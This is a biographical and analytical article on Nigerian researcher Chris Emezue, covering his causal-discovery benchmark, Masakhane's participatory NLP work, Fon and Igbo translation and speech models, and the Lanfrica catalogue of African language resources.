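# Chris Emezue: his career and his work on African language technology

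## Education, research posts and work on causality

Chris Emezue is a Nigerian mathematician and computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language in tasks such as translation and speech recognition. He focuses on African languages. His best-known projects are Lanfrica, an online catalogue of African language and AI resources that he founded, and NaijaVoices, a large dataset of recorded speech in Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. He has also done research on causality at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal.

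### From Kazan to Montreal

Emezue came to AI through mathematics. He told AIhub's *New voices in AI* in July 2022 that he had too many interests at school to choose one, until his mother advised mathematics because it would let him move into any scientific field later. A scholarship took him to Russia for his first degree. There he read François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, which introduced him to the subject and showed him a practical use for what he was studying. He also said he came to regret not taking probability very seriously as an undergraduate, because so much of machine learning relies on it.

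Emezue studied at Kazan Federal University, where he met Bonaventure Dossou, a mathematics student from Benin who became a regular co-author. According to Jacobs University's *Overcoming language barriers in Africa* (2020), both finished their bachelor's degrees with distinction and then moved to Germany, Dossou to Jacobs University in Bremen and Emezue to the Technical University of Munich.

Sources after 2020 are mostly short biographies, which websites and conference organisers tend to reuse, so they may be out of date. In July 2021, according to Voertaal's *Chris Emezue*, he was 23 and studying for a master's in Mathematics in Data Science in Munich. He was also an NLP researcher at the Siemens AI Lab and a research intern at Mila, under Dianbo Liu and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. By about 2022 he had worked in NLP research at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU), also in Munich.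 In July 2022 he told AIhub that he was still doing his master's in Munich and described himself as a visiting researcher at Mila. His website also lists work in 2022 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, where he organised a recording sprint to build a dataset of spoken digits in African languages.

It is unconfirmed whether Emezue completed either of his two master's programmes. Underline's *Chris Chinenye Emezue*, an undated biography from about 2023, describes him as a master's student at Munich and a research student at Mila. Mila's *Chris Emezue*, as it stood in January 2026, lists a research master's at the Université de Montréal instead. None of these biographies records the award of either degree or explains whether the Montreal programme followed the Munich one or replaced it.

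Emezue's main work appears to be Lanfrica, and he probably still had a research base in Montreal in late 2025. The newest dated page with any detail on his role is UCT's *Making African AI Visible* (2025), about a seminar he gave for the University of Cape Town on 5 November 2025. It introduces him as "Chris Emezue from Lanfrica Labs" and places his research at the University of Montreal and Mila. A 2026 speaker profile for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference (AMLD) describes him as building Lanfrica as a startup, but the organisers had used the same text for AMLD Africa in 2024. *Programme Details* (2026), the timetable for Deep Learning Indaba, a large African machine learning gathering, lists him on a panel of returning attendees advising newcomers on 2 August 2026, but doesn't name a post.

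Emezue reports that in 2023 he helped develop Nigeria's National Artificial Intelligence Policy as a volunteer expert and received a letter of commendation for this work. His website does not specify which parts of the policy he worked on, so his influence on the text is hard to judge.

### Low-resource languages and how researchers score systems

A low-resource language has too little digital text or speech to train models in the usual way, however many people speak it. Swahili, for example, has over 200 million speakers but only a fraction of the data available for French or Portuguese, according to *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), which presents a collection of text and speech in ten African languages. The same paper reports that fewer than 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have substantial NLP resources. Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Emezue told AIhub that many of them don't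 have even 5,000 sentences of usable text, and that some exist only in speech.

BLEU, one of two scores that recur in research on these languages, measures how much a machine translation overlaps with a human one. It counts the short runs of words that the two share and lowers the score if the machine's version is too short. The scale usually runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A sound translation can still score badly if its wording differs from the human one.

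Word error rate (WER) is the usual score for automatic speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says ten words and the system gets one wrong, misses one and adds one, the rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

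### Causal discovery

Emezue's other line of research, on causality, began during his Mila internship, around 2021. Ordinary machine learning models learn correlations, which can mislead anyone who acts on them. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those who take it may die at a higher rate than those who don't, even if the drug saves lives. Causal discovery tries to infer from data which variables affect which others. The result is usually a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

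In 2022 Emezue, Tristan Deleu and others co-authored the paper that introduced DAG-GFlowNet, a new method for this task. Emezue then led a comparison of that method with six older ones, *Benchmarking Bayesian Causal Discovery Methods for Downstream Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023). He wrote it with Drouin, Deleu, Stefan Bauer and Bengio, and they presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

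Their complaint was about how the field scored its methods. Researchers commonly counted how many arrows differed between the inferred graph and the true one. But people mostly want a causal graph in order to estimate what a treatment does, and a count of wrong arrows is a poor guide to that. One misplaced arrow may leave the estimate untouched or ruin it, depending on where it falls. So the authors scored each method on the estimates that followed from its graphs. The quantity they used was the average treatment effect:

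ATE(a, b) = E[Y | do(X = b)] − E[Y | do(X = a)]

Here X is the treatment, Y is the outcome and E stands for the average. The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets X to a value instead of observing cases where X happens to have it. The formula gives the average change in Y when X changes from a to b.

Observational data cannot always identify a single graph. If A causes B and B causes C, the data show the same pattern of dependence as if C caused B and B caused A. Graphs that the data cannot distinguish form a Markov equivalence class. The benchmark therefore took a Bayesian approach, in which a method returns many graphs, each appearing in proportion to its plausibility given the data. This is hard to compute because three variables allow 25 different graphs, and ten allow more than four quintillion.

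The seven methods deal with that number in different ways:

- PC removes and orients arrows by testing which variables are independent of each other, while GES searches greedily for the best-scoring graph. Both normally return a single answer, so the authors ran them repeatedly on resampled data.
- MC3 and Gadget wander from graph to graph at random, spending more time on the plausible ones.
- DiBS and BCDNets fit a simpler distribution that approximates the true one.
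- DAG-GFlowNet builds each graph one arrow at a time. It uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce objects with a probability proportional to a given score.

For the main tests, Emezue and colleagues generated random graphs of 20 variables and simulated either 20 or 100 observations from each. They repeated this 26 times for each method. For every graph that a method returned, they estimated the effect of each variable on every other, a total of 380 ordered pairs per graph and tens of millions of estimates overall. They also tested the methods on 853 real observations of 11 proteins in human immune cells, using a graph that biologists had inferred in 2005 as the reference.

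In each case they compared a method's effect estimates with those from all the graphs in the true graph's equivalence class. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the two distributions of estimates are, so lower is better. Precision is the share of the method's distinct effect values that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct values that the method found. Each cell below gives distance, precision and recall, in that order.

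| Method | Simulated, 20 observations | Simulated, 100 observations | Protein data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCDNets | 0.257 / 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.100 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.040 / 0.97 / 0.65 |
| PC | 0.256 / 0.52 / 0.79 | 0.178 / 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.038 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
| DiBS | 0.263 / 0.49 / 0.80 | 0.187 / 0.05 / 0.97 | 0.037 / 0.17 / 0.94 |
| MC3 | 0.297 / 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.177 / 0.06 / 0.93 | 0.041 / 0.46 / 0.86 |
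| Gadget | 0.304 / 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.244 / 0.02 / 0.91 | 0.038 / 0.42 / 0.92 |
| GES | 0.328 / 0.01 / 0.98 | 0.165 / 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.037 / 0.13 / 0.96 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 0.325 / 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.201 / 0.03 / 0.95 | 0.039 / 0.14 / 0.98 |

DAG-GFlowNet found nearly all the correct effect values, but it also produced many wrong ones. The authors argued that precision understated its performance, because most of the wrong values had almost no probability but still counted against it. When they ignored values with less than 5% of the probability, precision rose sharply for all the methods that had scored very low. This seems a fair point, but it doesn't fully explain the method's poor results. DAG-GFlowNet also came second from last in both simulated tests on the Wasserstein distance, which already gives little weight to improbable values.

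BCDNets has the best overall record, and with 100 observations its lead in distance is well beyond the margin of error. With 20 observations its tie with PC means little, since the standard errors are around 0.03. Its lead should also be treated with caution because the simulated data exactly matched its assumptions of linear relationships and Gaussian noise. On the protein data, the methods barely differ in distance, and that test was a single run.

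Four of the five authors had also worked on DAG-GFlowNet, which makes the unflattering figures easier to trust. In the workshop abstract, hosted by Drouin's employer, ServiceNow, Emezue and his colleagues credit GFlowNets with capturing "a wide range of useful and diverse ATE modes", meaning effect values. In the version of 30 July 2023, they instead credit "some of the algorithms" and add that some methods learn many improbable values, a summary that fits the table better.

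Emezue was also one of six authors who contributed to the implementation and experiments for *GFlowOut*, which uses the same kind of network to address neural networks' tendency to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. Dropout, a standard technique, switches off parts of a network at random. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2022) instead trained a GFlowNet to choose which parts to switch off for each input. They reported better results than other dropout methods on most tests with distorted images, and slightly better predictions of deaths among intensive-care patients at a hospital whose records the model had not seen.

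### His 2022 view of scale

Emezue connected his two lines of work when he spoke to AIhub in July 2022. He thought research had shown that more computing power and bigger models, which many people then believed would solve most problems in AI, "may not be the only future of AI". He saw generalisation, or getting a model to cope with data or situations unlike those it had trained on, as one of the main difficulties for the next five to ten years, if not the main one. He treated learning from very little data as part of the same problem, and low-resource languages as an obvious case of it, because not enough text exists in them to train a huge model.

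He proposed causality as the way forward. A model that has learned only correlations may fail when circumstances change, whereas one that has learned what causes what is more likely to still work. He saw causality and African language work as complementary because progress in causality would help machine learning manage with less data. The argument is plausible, but his own causality papers do not test it, as neither used African language data. The benchmark used simulated data and proteins, and GFlowOut used images, questions about images and hospital records.

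The interviewer also invited him to pose a question for the next guest. He asked whether artificial general intelligence could arrive within 20 years at the current pace. He called the matter very controversial and did not give an answer.

Developments since 2022 have partly contradicted his view. Larger models have become far more capable and now do many tasks from an instruction or a handful of examples, which he had described as unsolved. Some of the evidence comes from MasakhaNEWS, a later paper he co-authored, which tested news classification in 16 African languages. ChatGPT averaged an F1 score of 70 with no training examples, according to the abstract on his Mila profile. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Full training on the task reached 92.6, and another method reached 86.0 with only ten examples per topic, so a little local data still improved results considerably.

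His worry about low-resource languages has held up better. In October 2026, Barker (2026), in *Africa’s AI challenge*, still reported a lack of African linguistic representation in machine learning. Some progress has come by means other than scale. Whitehead (2026), in *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*, describes open models from Tether AI Research that run entirely on a phone or laptop, without an internet connection. The models are a real advance for speakers of those 19 languages, which make up about 1% of the languages on the continent.

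Causality researchers have started to use large language models in their methods. *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot* (2025) introduces CATE-B, an assistant that combines a language model with causal discovery algorithms to help people estimate treatment effects. Like Emezue's benchmark, the paper compares discovery methods by the effect estimates they lead to.

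## Research with Bonaventure Dossou and the Masakhane community

Much of Emezue's work on African languages grew out of Masakhane, an online community that builds NLP for these languages with African researchers and speakers. Its name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu. Emezue joined the community, which was started by two South Africans, Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, according to Slator's *The Masakhane Project Puts Africa on the Machine Translation Map*. Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, date its founding to the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba.

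Emezue and Dossou were still undergraduates in Russia when they joined Masakhane. In a July 2021 interview with Voertaal, *Masakhane leads the way for low-resourced African languages online*, Dossou said they had looked for such a community because most research focused on English and other European languages.

### What participatory research means

In participatory research, people without formal research training help carry out the research. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) places crowdsourcing at the lowest level of participation, because contributors only supply data. At the highest level, participants also help define the problem, analyse the data and interpret the results. Masakhane aims for the higher end of this range.

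Masakhane's members include writers, translators, curators who select and check texts, technologists who train models, and evaluators who judge the output. Members need no qualifications to join and can change roles. Someone who wants to translate school materials into their own language may later train a model with the help of tutorials and a mentor. One Namibian member ran sessions with speakers of Damara to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. Members hold weekly video meetings and vote on the agenda. By late 2020 the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

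The community also tries to share credit. Both of these 2020 papers list ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", as first author to represent the whole community. Orife and colleagues put the other names in random order to protest the status that researchers attach to author order.

One practical reason for working this way is that people who assemble a dataset in a language they can't read can't check the translations. Emezue argued more broadly to Voertaal that people wrongly treat the lack of resources as purely a data problem when it is a problem of society. Nekoto and colleagues give the example of colonial governments that imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages.

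Emezue contributed to Masakhane mainly as a researcher. He is one of nearly 50 co-authors on Nekoto and colleagues' paper, which won the Wikimedia Foundation's first Research Award of the Year in 2021. The paper presented 46 benchmark translation models, mostly from English into African languages, contributed by 33 members. It is unclear which parts Emezue worked on, but the paper cites his Fon project with Dossou as an example of members publishing their own research.

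### Translating Fon into French

About two million people speak Fon, mostly in Benin, and it is the only language Dossou's mother speaks. Dossou had spoken French at school and with his father, so his Fon had become rusty. He told Jacobs University that after he moved abroad, he did not always understand his mother's voice messages and sometimes had to ask his sister to translate. This led him and Emezue to start building a Fon-to-French translator, which they called FFR. It worked on text, so it could not translate the voice messages directly. Dossou also built a phone keyboard for African languages with two other friends, and by October 2020 his mother was using it to write to him.

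The first data came through Masakhane and consisted of Bible texts, which Dossou said had little to do with daily conversation. Dossou and Emezue then assembled a dataset of 117,029 Fon-French pairs, described in *FFR V1.0* (2020). About a quarter came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness texts in many languages. The rest came from BeninLangues, a website with vocabulary, short expressions, proverbs and the Bible from Genesis to Psalm 79. More than half of the Fon entries had five words or fewer, so many were more like dictionary entries than ordinary sentences.

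Fon is a tonal language, in which pitch can change the meaning of a word. Accents mark the tone in writing: *tó* means "ears" and *tò* means "sea". The default text processing removed the accents and turned both words into *to*. In *FFR v1.1*, Dossou and Emezue (2020) kept the accents by using NFC, a form of Unicode (the standard for storing text on computers) that stores a letter and its accent as one character. Another form, NFD, splits them into a plain letter and a separate accent, which software can then discard. With NFC, their model could treat *tó* and *tò* as different words.

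The model had an encoder that read the Fon sentence and a decoder that produced the French. An attention mechanism helped the decoder focus on the relevant Fon words at each step. Dossou and Emezue trained the model with and without the tone marks. They also asked Fon speakers to recheck the data, because automatic cleaning had missed many wrong or incomplete translations. This review removed more than half of the dataset, but the model's scores rose.

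| Dataset | Pairs | BLEU without tone marks | BLEU with tone marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 117,029 | 24.53 | 30.55 |
| After speakers checked it | 53,975 | 27.80 | 37.15 |

Tone marks added about 6 points on the first dataset and 9 on the second. This is good evidence for keeping them, since each comparison used the same data. The benefit of the speakers' checking is harder to measure because the test sentences came from the same datasets. The test therefore changed as well, and a cleaner test is easier to do well on.

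Dossou and Emezue also had doubts about BLEU. In one case the model produced the French for "massage oneself with the remedy" where the reference translation had "anoint with medicine", and it scored zero on BLEU. So they asked five speakers to rate 100 selected translations from 0 to 1, first against the Fon sentence alone (t) and then with the reference translation as well (tᵣ). The final score was 0.7t + 0.3tᵣ, averaged over the speakers, though the weights are somewhat arbitrary. The "remedy" translation scored 0.95 on this measure.

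### Letting speakers mark the phrases

Before a model can translate a sentence, software splits it into tokens, usually words or pieces of words. This works poorly for Fon expressions whose meaning is not the sum of their words. *Un* on its own expresses surprise, for example, but *un do ganji* means "I am fine". A model that Dossou and Emezue trained on single words translated one Fon proverb as a statement about a monkey entering life with its head and its destiny. When a speaker grouped the words, the translation became "Every human being is born with his chances".

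Dossou and Emezue (2021) tested this idea in *Crowdsourced Phrase-Based Tokenization for Low-Resourced Neural Machine Translation* with eight people who spoke both Fon and French. The speakers spent about 350 hours marking meaningful expressions and matching them to their French equivalents. The data grew from 8,074 pairs of proverbs and everyday sentences to 25,383 when the team split long sentences into short expressions. The software can then process a new sentence without the speakers' help by finding every recorded expression in it and discarding any that sits inside a longer one.

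| Type of token | BLEU, Fon to French | BLEU, French to Fon |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 6.80 | 15.65 |
| Pieces of words | 7.60 | 25.68 |
| Phrases found automatically | 38.90 | 38.74 |
| Expressions marked by speakers | 66.60 | 49.37 |

The speakers' knowledge probably did help, but the score of 66.60 probably makes the method look better than it is. The test had only 155 sentences, which the authors picked to see how well the models handled longer expressions. They also did not tune the system that used pieces of words, and acknowledge that tuning might have improved it. Splitting sentences into expressions may also have left parts of the test sentences in the training data, and they don't report checking for this.

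By Masakhane's definition, this project was fairly close to crowdsourcing. Dossou and Emezue thank two of the annotators by name in the paper, but list only themselves as authors. However, Dossou came from a Fon-speaking family, so the research did not come entirely from outside the language community.

### Speech recognition for Fon and Igbo

Emezue told Voertaal that he thought the future of African NLP lay in speech, because people communicate most African culture by voice. He and Dossou had already built speech recognition models for Fon and Igbo in *OkwuGbé* (Dossou and Emezue, 2021), whose name combines the Igbo word for speech and the Fon word for languages. They converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image of how the frequencies in a sound change over time, and trained a neural network to predict the written characters from it.

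For Fon, they used about 10 hours of recordings by 28 speakers. Their best model had a word error rate (WER) of 42.50%, slightly better than the 44.09% of the best earlier system that kept the tone marks. The dataset had over 10,000 recordings of only about 1,500 phrases, so many of the test phrases may have appeared in the training data. The earlier researchers had reached 14.83%, but only after they removed the tone marks and added language models, which help predict the next word.

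Speech recognition for Igbo was harder. Dossou and Emezue licensed about 207 hours of telephone speech, much of it noisy, and kept only 2.5 hours after cleaning. WER was 55.03% with the cleaned data and 97.99% without cleaning. The cleaned test set had just 100 clips, and part of the improvement may have come from testing on clearer recordings. The transcripts had also lost their tone marks before the researchers received them, so the Igbo model could not learn tone marking, which had mattered so much for Fon.

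### MMTAfrica and AfroLM

Emezue also wanted to translate directly from one African language to another. *MMTAfrica* (Emezue and Dossou, 2022) describes their entry for a 2021 machine translation competition, a single model for Fon, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, plus English and French. They fine-tuned the 580-million-parameter version of mT5, an existing multilingual model. The training data ranged from over 186,000 translation pairs for Swahili to English down to 2,400 for Fon to French. For pairs of African languages, most of the text was biblical or came from the internet.

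To make up for the shortage, they used text that existed in only one language. In back-translation, the model might translate an Igbo sentence into Xhosa and then learn to turn its own Xhosa back into the original Igbo. In reconstruction, the researchers swapped and deleted words in a sentence at random, and the model learned to restore it.

They compared MMTAfrica with an earlier multilingual model, M2M, on 1,012 sentences from FLORES, a standard test. MMTAfrica did better in 27 of 28 translation directions. The biggest gain was from Xhosa to Swahili, where the score on spBLEU, a version of BLEU, rose from 6.14 to 29.47. The only loss was from Swahili to English, where the score fell from 30.43 to 27.67. Back-translation and reconstruction together improved scores in 24 of the directions but slightly lowered them in all four directions into English. For Fon and Kinyarwanda, they used their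 own test set, which had only 30 to 90 sentences per direction.

This result was soon out of date. Jiao, Tu and colleagues (2022) report in *Tencent's Multilingual Machine Translation System for WMT22 Large-Scale African Languages* that Tencent's system ranked first on automatic scores for African languages in the 2022 competition. Emezue was on a different team that year, which tried to improve translation by filtering bad sentence pairs out of the training data.

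Dossou, Emezue and six others trained the model AfroLM from scratch, instead of adapting an existing one, on about 0.73 GB of news text in 23 African languages (Dossou, Tonja and colleagues, *AfroLM*, 2022). The model learns by filling in missing words, and researchers can then fine-tune it for tasks such as finding names in a text. Emezue is the last of the paper's eight authors.

The team calls its method self-active learning. In ordinary active learning, a second model chooses the most useful new training examples, but AfroLM has to produce its own. The team held back 20% of the text, picked sentences from it at random, and had the model replace roughly the last 15% of each sentence, one word at a time. They added the results to the training data and retrained the model from scratch, for three rounds in all. They describe AfroLM as identifying the most beneficial samples, but this seems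 overstated, since the sentences are chosen at random and the model only writes new endings.

On a test of finding names and dates in ten languages, AfroLM's average F1 score was 80.13 with this method and 68.06 without it. AfroXLMR, which had 14 times as much training data, scored 81.90. The 12-point gain probably overstates the method's contribution. AfriBERTa, an earlier model that other researchers trained from scratch on a similar amount of text, scored 79.10 without the method, which suggests that the version of AfroLM used for comparison was unusually weak. Dossou and colleagues warn that training favours the languages with the most text. Swahili had over 1.9 million sentences and Bambara had 6,618.

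### Larger collaborations and later projects

Emezue is also an author of many papers that he did not lead. His list in the ACL Anthology, an online library of NLP papers, includes three large Masakhane projects from 2023 on which he is one of dozens of authors:

- MasakhaNEWS, the news classification dataset.
- MasakhaPOS, which labels parts of speech in 20 African languages.
- AfriQA, a set of over 12,000 questions in 10 African languages, for systems that look for the answers in texts in other languages.

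These papers are evidence that he took part in the community's work, but they say little about how much of it was his.

Emezue led the IgboAPI project and was the first of 14 authors on its 2024 paper. IgboAPI is an Igbo-English dictionary dataset that covers several dialects. Igbo has about 30 dialects, some of which are not mutually intelligible, and the lack of dialect data had complicated Masakhane members' evaluation of Igbo translations in 2020. When Emezue and his co-authors fine-tuned existing translation systems on the dataset, the systems became significantly better at handling sentences with dialect variation.

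Two other papers were again about speech. AccentFold (2024), on which he is third of five authors, deals with African accents that are missing from the training data. The team trained a model to represent over 100 accents by how similar they sound, then used those similarities to choose which accents to train on when the target accent was new. This reduced the word error rate by a relative 4.6%, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 28.6%.

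In 2025 Emezue was last author of a study of speech recognition for people who mix Yoruba and English, a practice called code-switching. Even before fine-tuning, models made for a single language did better on mixed speech than Whisper Large v3, a much larger multilingual model from OpenAI. Fine-tuning the single-language models cut their word error rate by over 20% on mixed and Yoruba speech, but made them somewhat worse at recognizing English.

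### Religious data, volunteers and how the field has changed

A good score on religious text may be a poor guide to how well a system translates other text. Nekoto and colleagues tested this in 2020 by having models trained mostly on JW300 translate a COVID-19 survey with 39 questions and statements. Volunteers corrected the output, and the researchers scored the models against the corrected versions. The English-to-Fon model fell from 31.07 BLEU on JW300 to 15.43 on the survey, and the Igbo model from 34.85 to 11.94. Scoring a model against corrections of its own output usually favours the model, so the real drops may have been larger. The Yoruba model's score rose from 38.62 to 85.92, apparently because the evaluator changed very little. FFR used similar sources, so its scores probably also overstate how well it would translate conversation.

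Masakhane's best reply is that its own members exposed the problem. Eleven volunteers evaluated 707 translations within ten days, which a team without speakers of the languages could not have done. Better data also doesn't have to mean huge datasets. In a 2022 study, Emezue and 44 co-authors found that the most effective way to adapt large pre-trained models to new African languages and to news was to fine-tune them on a small number of high-quality translations.

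It is less clear whether volunteers can keep this up. The phrase-marking project took 350 hours for one language, and Africa has more than 2,000 languages. Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) report in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* that Mozilla's Common Voice, a platform for donated recordings, has been used for few African languages, partly because volunteers are hard to find and contributors get too little credit. Masakhane's shared authorship gives contributors credit but not pay. Grants have helped pay for its larger datasets. According to Ars Electronica's *Masakhane*, the community had over 1,000 researchers by about 2023 and had received support from Google, the Lacuna Fund and the German development agency GIZ.

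Research on African NLP has grown since FFR. Alabi and colleagues reviewed 734 papers and found that annual output rose from about 47 in 2019 to more than 207 in 2023. They hypothesize that community groups such as Masakhane, new multilingual resources and dedicated funding drove the growth. This is plausible, though three of the four authors have worked on Masakhane projects themselves.

Methods have changed too, and about 44% of the papers used transfer learning, mostly by building on word representations or pre-trained models, as MMTAfrica did. Researchers have also developed alternatives to BLEU, which Alabi and colleagues consider inadequate for these languages.

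Other weaknesses of the early projects remain. More than 70% of the African languages and dialects in the survey appear in fewer than five papers. Of the 350 papers that created datasets, 106 did so by translation, often from English, and translated text can leave out the culture of the people who will use the technology. Few African languages have more than 100 hours of speech for training recognition systems. Emezue later tried to address this shortage with NaijaVoices.

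## Lanfrica and the problem of finding African language resources

Emezue and Dossou told the AI magazine ActuIA that they found no earlier work to build on when they made their Fon translator. They came to think that much research on African languages existed but was too hard to find. Lanfrica, the online catalogue that Emezue founded, is meant to make it easier to find. It lists datasets, papers, models and other resources by language and links to the sites that hold them.

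### Missing, hidden and unusable data

Discoverability is whether someone who needs a resource can find out that it exists and where it is. A researcher who searches for a dataset and finds nothing can't tell whether nobody has made one or it is just hard to find. Collecting the data may take months, which is unnecessary if the researcher only needs a link to an existing dataset. Sometimes a researcher finds a dataset but can't use it because the licence forbids it or the owner never released the files.

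In *Lanfrica*, Emezue and Dossou (2020) describe an imaginary "Researcher A" who wants to build a Fon-French translator. Others have already built one, but Researcher A would have to track them down and interview them to learn how their translators scored and which test sentences they used. It is easier to start from scratch and publish the results without comparing them with anything.

At his Cape Town seminar in November 2025, Emezue gave the example of Ibibio, a language of southern Nigeria. A Google search for an Ibibio translation dataset was likely to return the answer "There are no widely recognized datasets for Ibibio." He then showed the audience such a dataset. According to UCT, it had 1,820 lines of translations, and its creators had published it openly years earlier in Google Sheets, which ordinary searches rarely reach.

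The search result was not strictly false, since a dataset can exist without being "widely recognized", but most people would still have stopped looking. In the abstract for the talk, UCT's *Lanfrica, open science, open access, and AI in Africa* (2025), Emezue wrote that people often assume information doesn't exist when they can't find it. But Ibibio also had a real shortage of data, because 1,820 lines is very little for training a translation model. That same month, *Ibom NLP* (2025) introduced a separate translation dataset for Ibibio and three neighbouring languages.

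A larger study suggests that hidden data is common. In *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, Tan and Duan (2026) looked up the world's 200 most widely spoken languages in two major catalogues and found few or no datasets for 141 of them. They then searched research papers for datasets in those 141 languages, using a language model to pick out candidates and checking them by hand. They found 609 datasets in 53 of the languages, but only 356 were still openly available through working links. They found none for the other 88 languages, though they looked at no more than 400 papers per language and may have missed some. The languages come from all over the world, so the proportions for Africa could differ.

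Researchers can find some Fon and Hausa data that they cannot use. Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe*, counted roughly 170,000 words of Fon text outside translation datasets. About 134,000 of them were on the Jehovah's Witness website, whose terms forbid machine learning. For Hausa, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that the creators of one good dataset announced it but never released it. Another, TukaBench, has 300 Hausa items online, while the paper about it describes 986. A catalogue would probably miss the missing items, because the paper and the download page both exist and only someone who counts the items in the files will notice.

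### How Lanfrica began

Emezue had the idea for Lanfrica in 2020, while he and Dossou were discussing NLP for African languages in their room in Russia. Their first plan covered only machine translation. For each language, the site would list papers and projects, link to the test data and show the BLEU scores, so that a researcher could see at once which results to beat. Translation researchers said the site would save a lot of searching and bring their work to the right readers better than Google Scholar, which covers every subject.

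The founders hoped to launch the site in time to present the 2020 paper, but it took much longer. In June 2021, while it was still in development, Lanfrica won a UNESCO startup competition at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Handel Emezue, a software engineer and researcher at a Nigerian university, joined in October 2021 and laid the groundwork for the website and the system behind it. Chris Emezue and Dossou focused on how to link resources to languages, and Daria Yasafova helped add open datasets. AIhub's *Lanfrica* (2022) names Chris Emezue as founder, and Dossou and Handel Emezue as co-founders. Lanfrica officially launched on 15 February 2022, according to MultiLingual's *Lanfrica launches catalog of African language resources*.

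The founders paid for all of this themselves. A month after the launch, Dossou told AIhub that grants would have spared them from worrying about the cost, and Handel Emezue said they needed funding and partners to expand.

### How the catalogue works

The team started with the repositories of organisations that share work on African languages. They wrote software to crawl these sites and collect each resource's metadata, such as its title, language, type and location. The software then has to work out which African language each resource is in.

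Matching resources to languages is the hardest step. Emezue wrote in *New open source tool catalogs African language resources* that Lanfrica covered 2,199 African languages at launch, including extinct ones. Many of these languages have several names, and searching text for each name produces many false positives. For example, Ewe is a language of Ghana and Togo, but "ewe" is also English for a female sheep, so a simple search could file a paper on sheep farming under the language. A paper may also mention a language without containing any data in that language.

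A simple search can also miss datasets listed under another name for the language. Fon, for example, is also called Fongbe, so Adjovi and colleagues searched every platform for both names and for the language's three-letter code.

Some resources don't name their language. Emezue wrote that Lanfrica's algorithms could still identify it "with much effectiveness", but he did not give an error rate. The algorithms probably don't work equally well for every language. AfroLID, a language identification tool featured on Lanfrica's podcast, covers 517 African languages and varieties, less than a quarter of the number in the catalogue.

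Once the software has identified the language, Lanfrica adds the metadata to its catalogue with a link to the original site, but does not copy the resource itself. The 2020 paper gives copyright as the reason. Emezue later told AIhub that linking brings attention to a resource while leaving it under its owner's licence. Linking probably also kept costs down for the self-funded team.

The founders designed the database to take new kinds of records and connections. When a company offered language tests, which the founders had not planned for, they could add a new type of record. They also wanted to connect each paper to the datasets it introduces or uses, so that someone who finds one can find the other.

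Users can add resources as well. The 2020 design also let visitors recommend a researcher, whom Lanfrica would email for details of their work, so people who did no research themselves could still help fill the catalogue. Two users may add the same dataset, though. In March 2022 Emezue said he was working on removing duplicates and on tests to check that users' links worked. It is unclear how well either works today.

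### What the counts show

Lanfrica also shows how many resources it has for each language. In early 2022 it listed 28 NLP resources for Afrikaans and eight for Swati, both spoken in South Africa. It listed none for nine of ten languages in the Gbe group, which includes Fon. Emezue argued that such figures could help funders direct money to neglected languages.

These counts are now well out of date. The newest available are from May 2026, when Adjovi and colleagues reported 18 resources for Fon and over 60 for Hausa. The newer counts include models, so they can't be compared directly with the 2022 figures, which covered only datasets.

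A low count may also mean that the catalogue is incomplete, so a count of zero on Lanfrica is a good reason to look into a language but doesn't prove that no data exists. For Indonesian, Tan and Duan report that one general catalogue lists 31 resources and a regional project lists 137, while their own search of research papers found 196 datasets.

A count doesn't measure quality either. The survey by Adjovi and colleagues relied on existing documentation and did no systematic quality checks. It lists FFR, Emezue and Dossou's Fon-French dataset, at its size before the speakers' review removed more than half of it. If even a careful survey can repeat the older figure, a catalogue that gathers its metadata automatically is likely to do so too.

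### How useful Lanfrica has been

The same survey is the best independent evidence that researchers use Lanfrica. Adjovi and colleagues considered every Lanfrica entry for the two languages and also searched Hugging Face, Kaggle, Zenodo, GitHub and the catalogue of a European language resources association. They found 30 datasets containing Hausa on Kaggle, about half the number of resources they found on Lanfrica.

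However, they also write that someone building a Fon translator still has to search several sites, with "no consolidated guide" to what exists. Researcher A had a similar problem with the same language six years earlier. They built their own website, which gives links and a summary for each resource, and their survey records size, subject, format and licence. Lanfrica seems to have made resources easier to find without giving researchers all they need to choose between them.

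Most of the other evidence is anecdotal and comes from the founders. Emezue said he used Lanfrica to look for Swahili speech data, and Dossou said the team had directed people to a speech dataset they needed. In July 2022 Emezue reported "a lot of very positive feedback". None of this shows how many people use the site or how often it leads to new research. Setaka and Trollip, in *Resource Repositories and linking resources* (2022), cite a Lanfrica blog post that says the site links to all the papers and datasets from an African NLP workshop. They point out that putting resources online doesn't guarantee anyone will use them.

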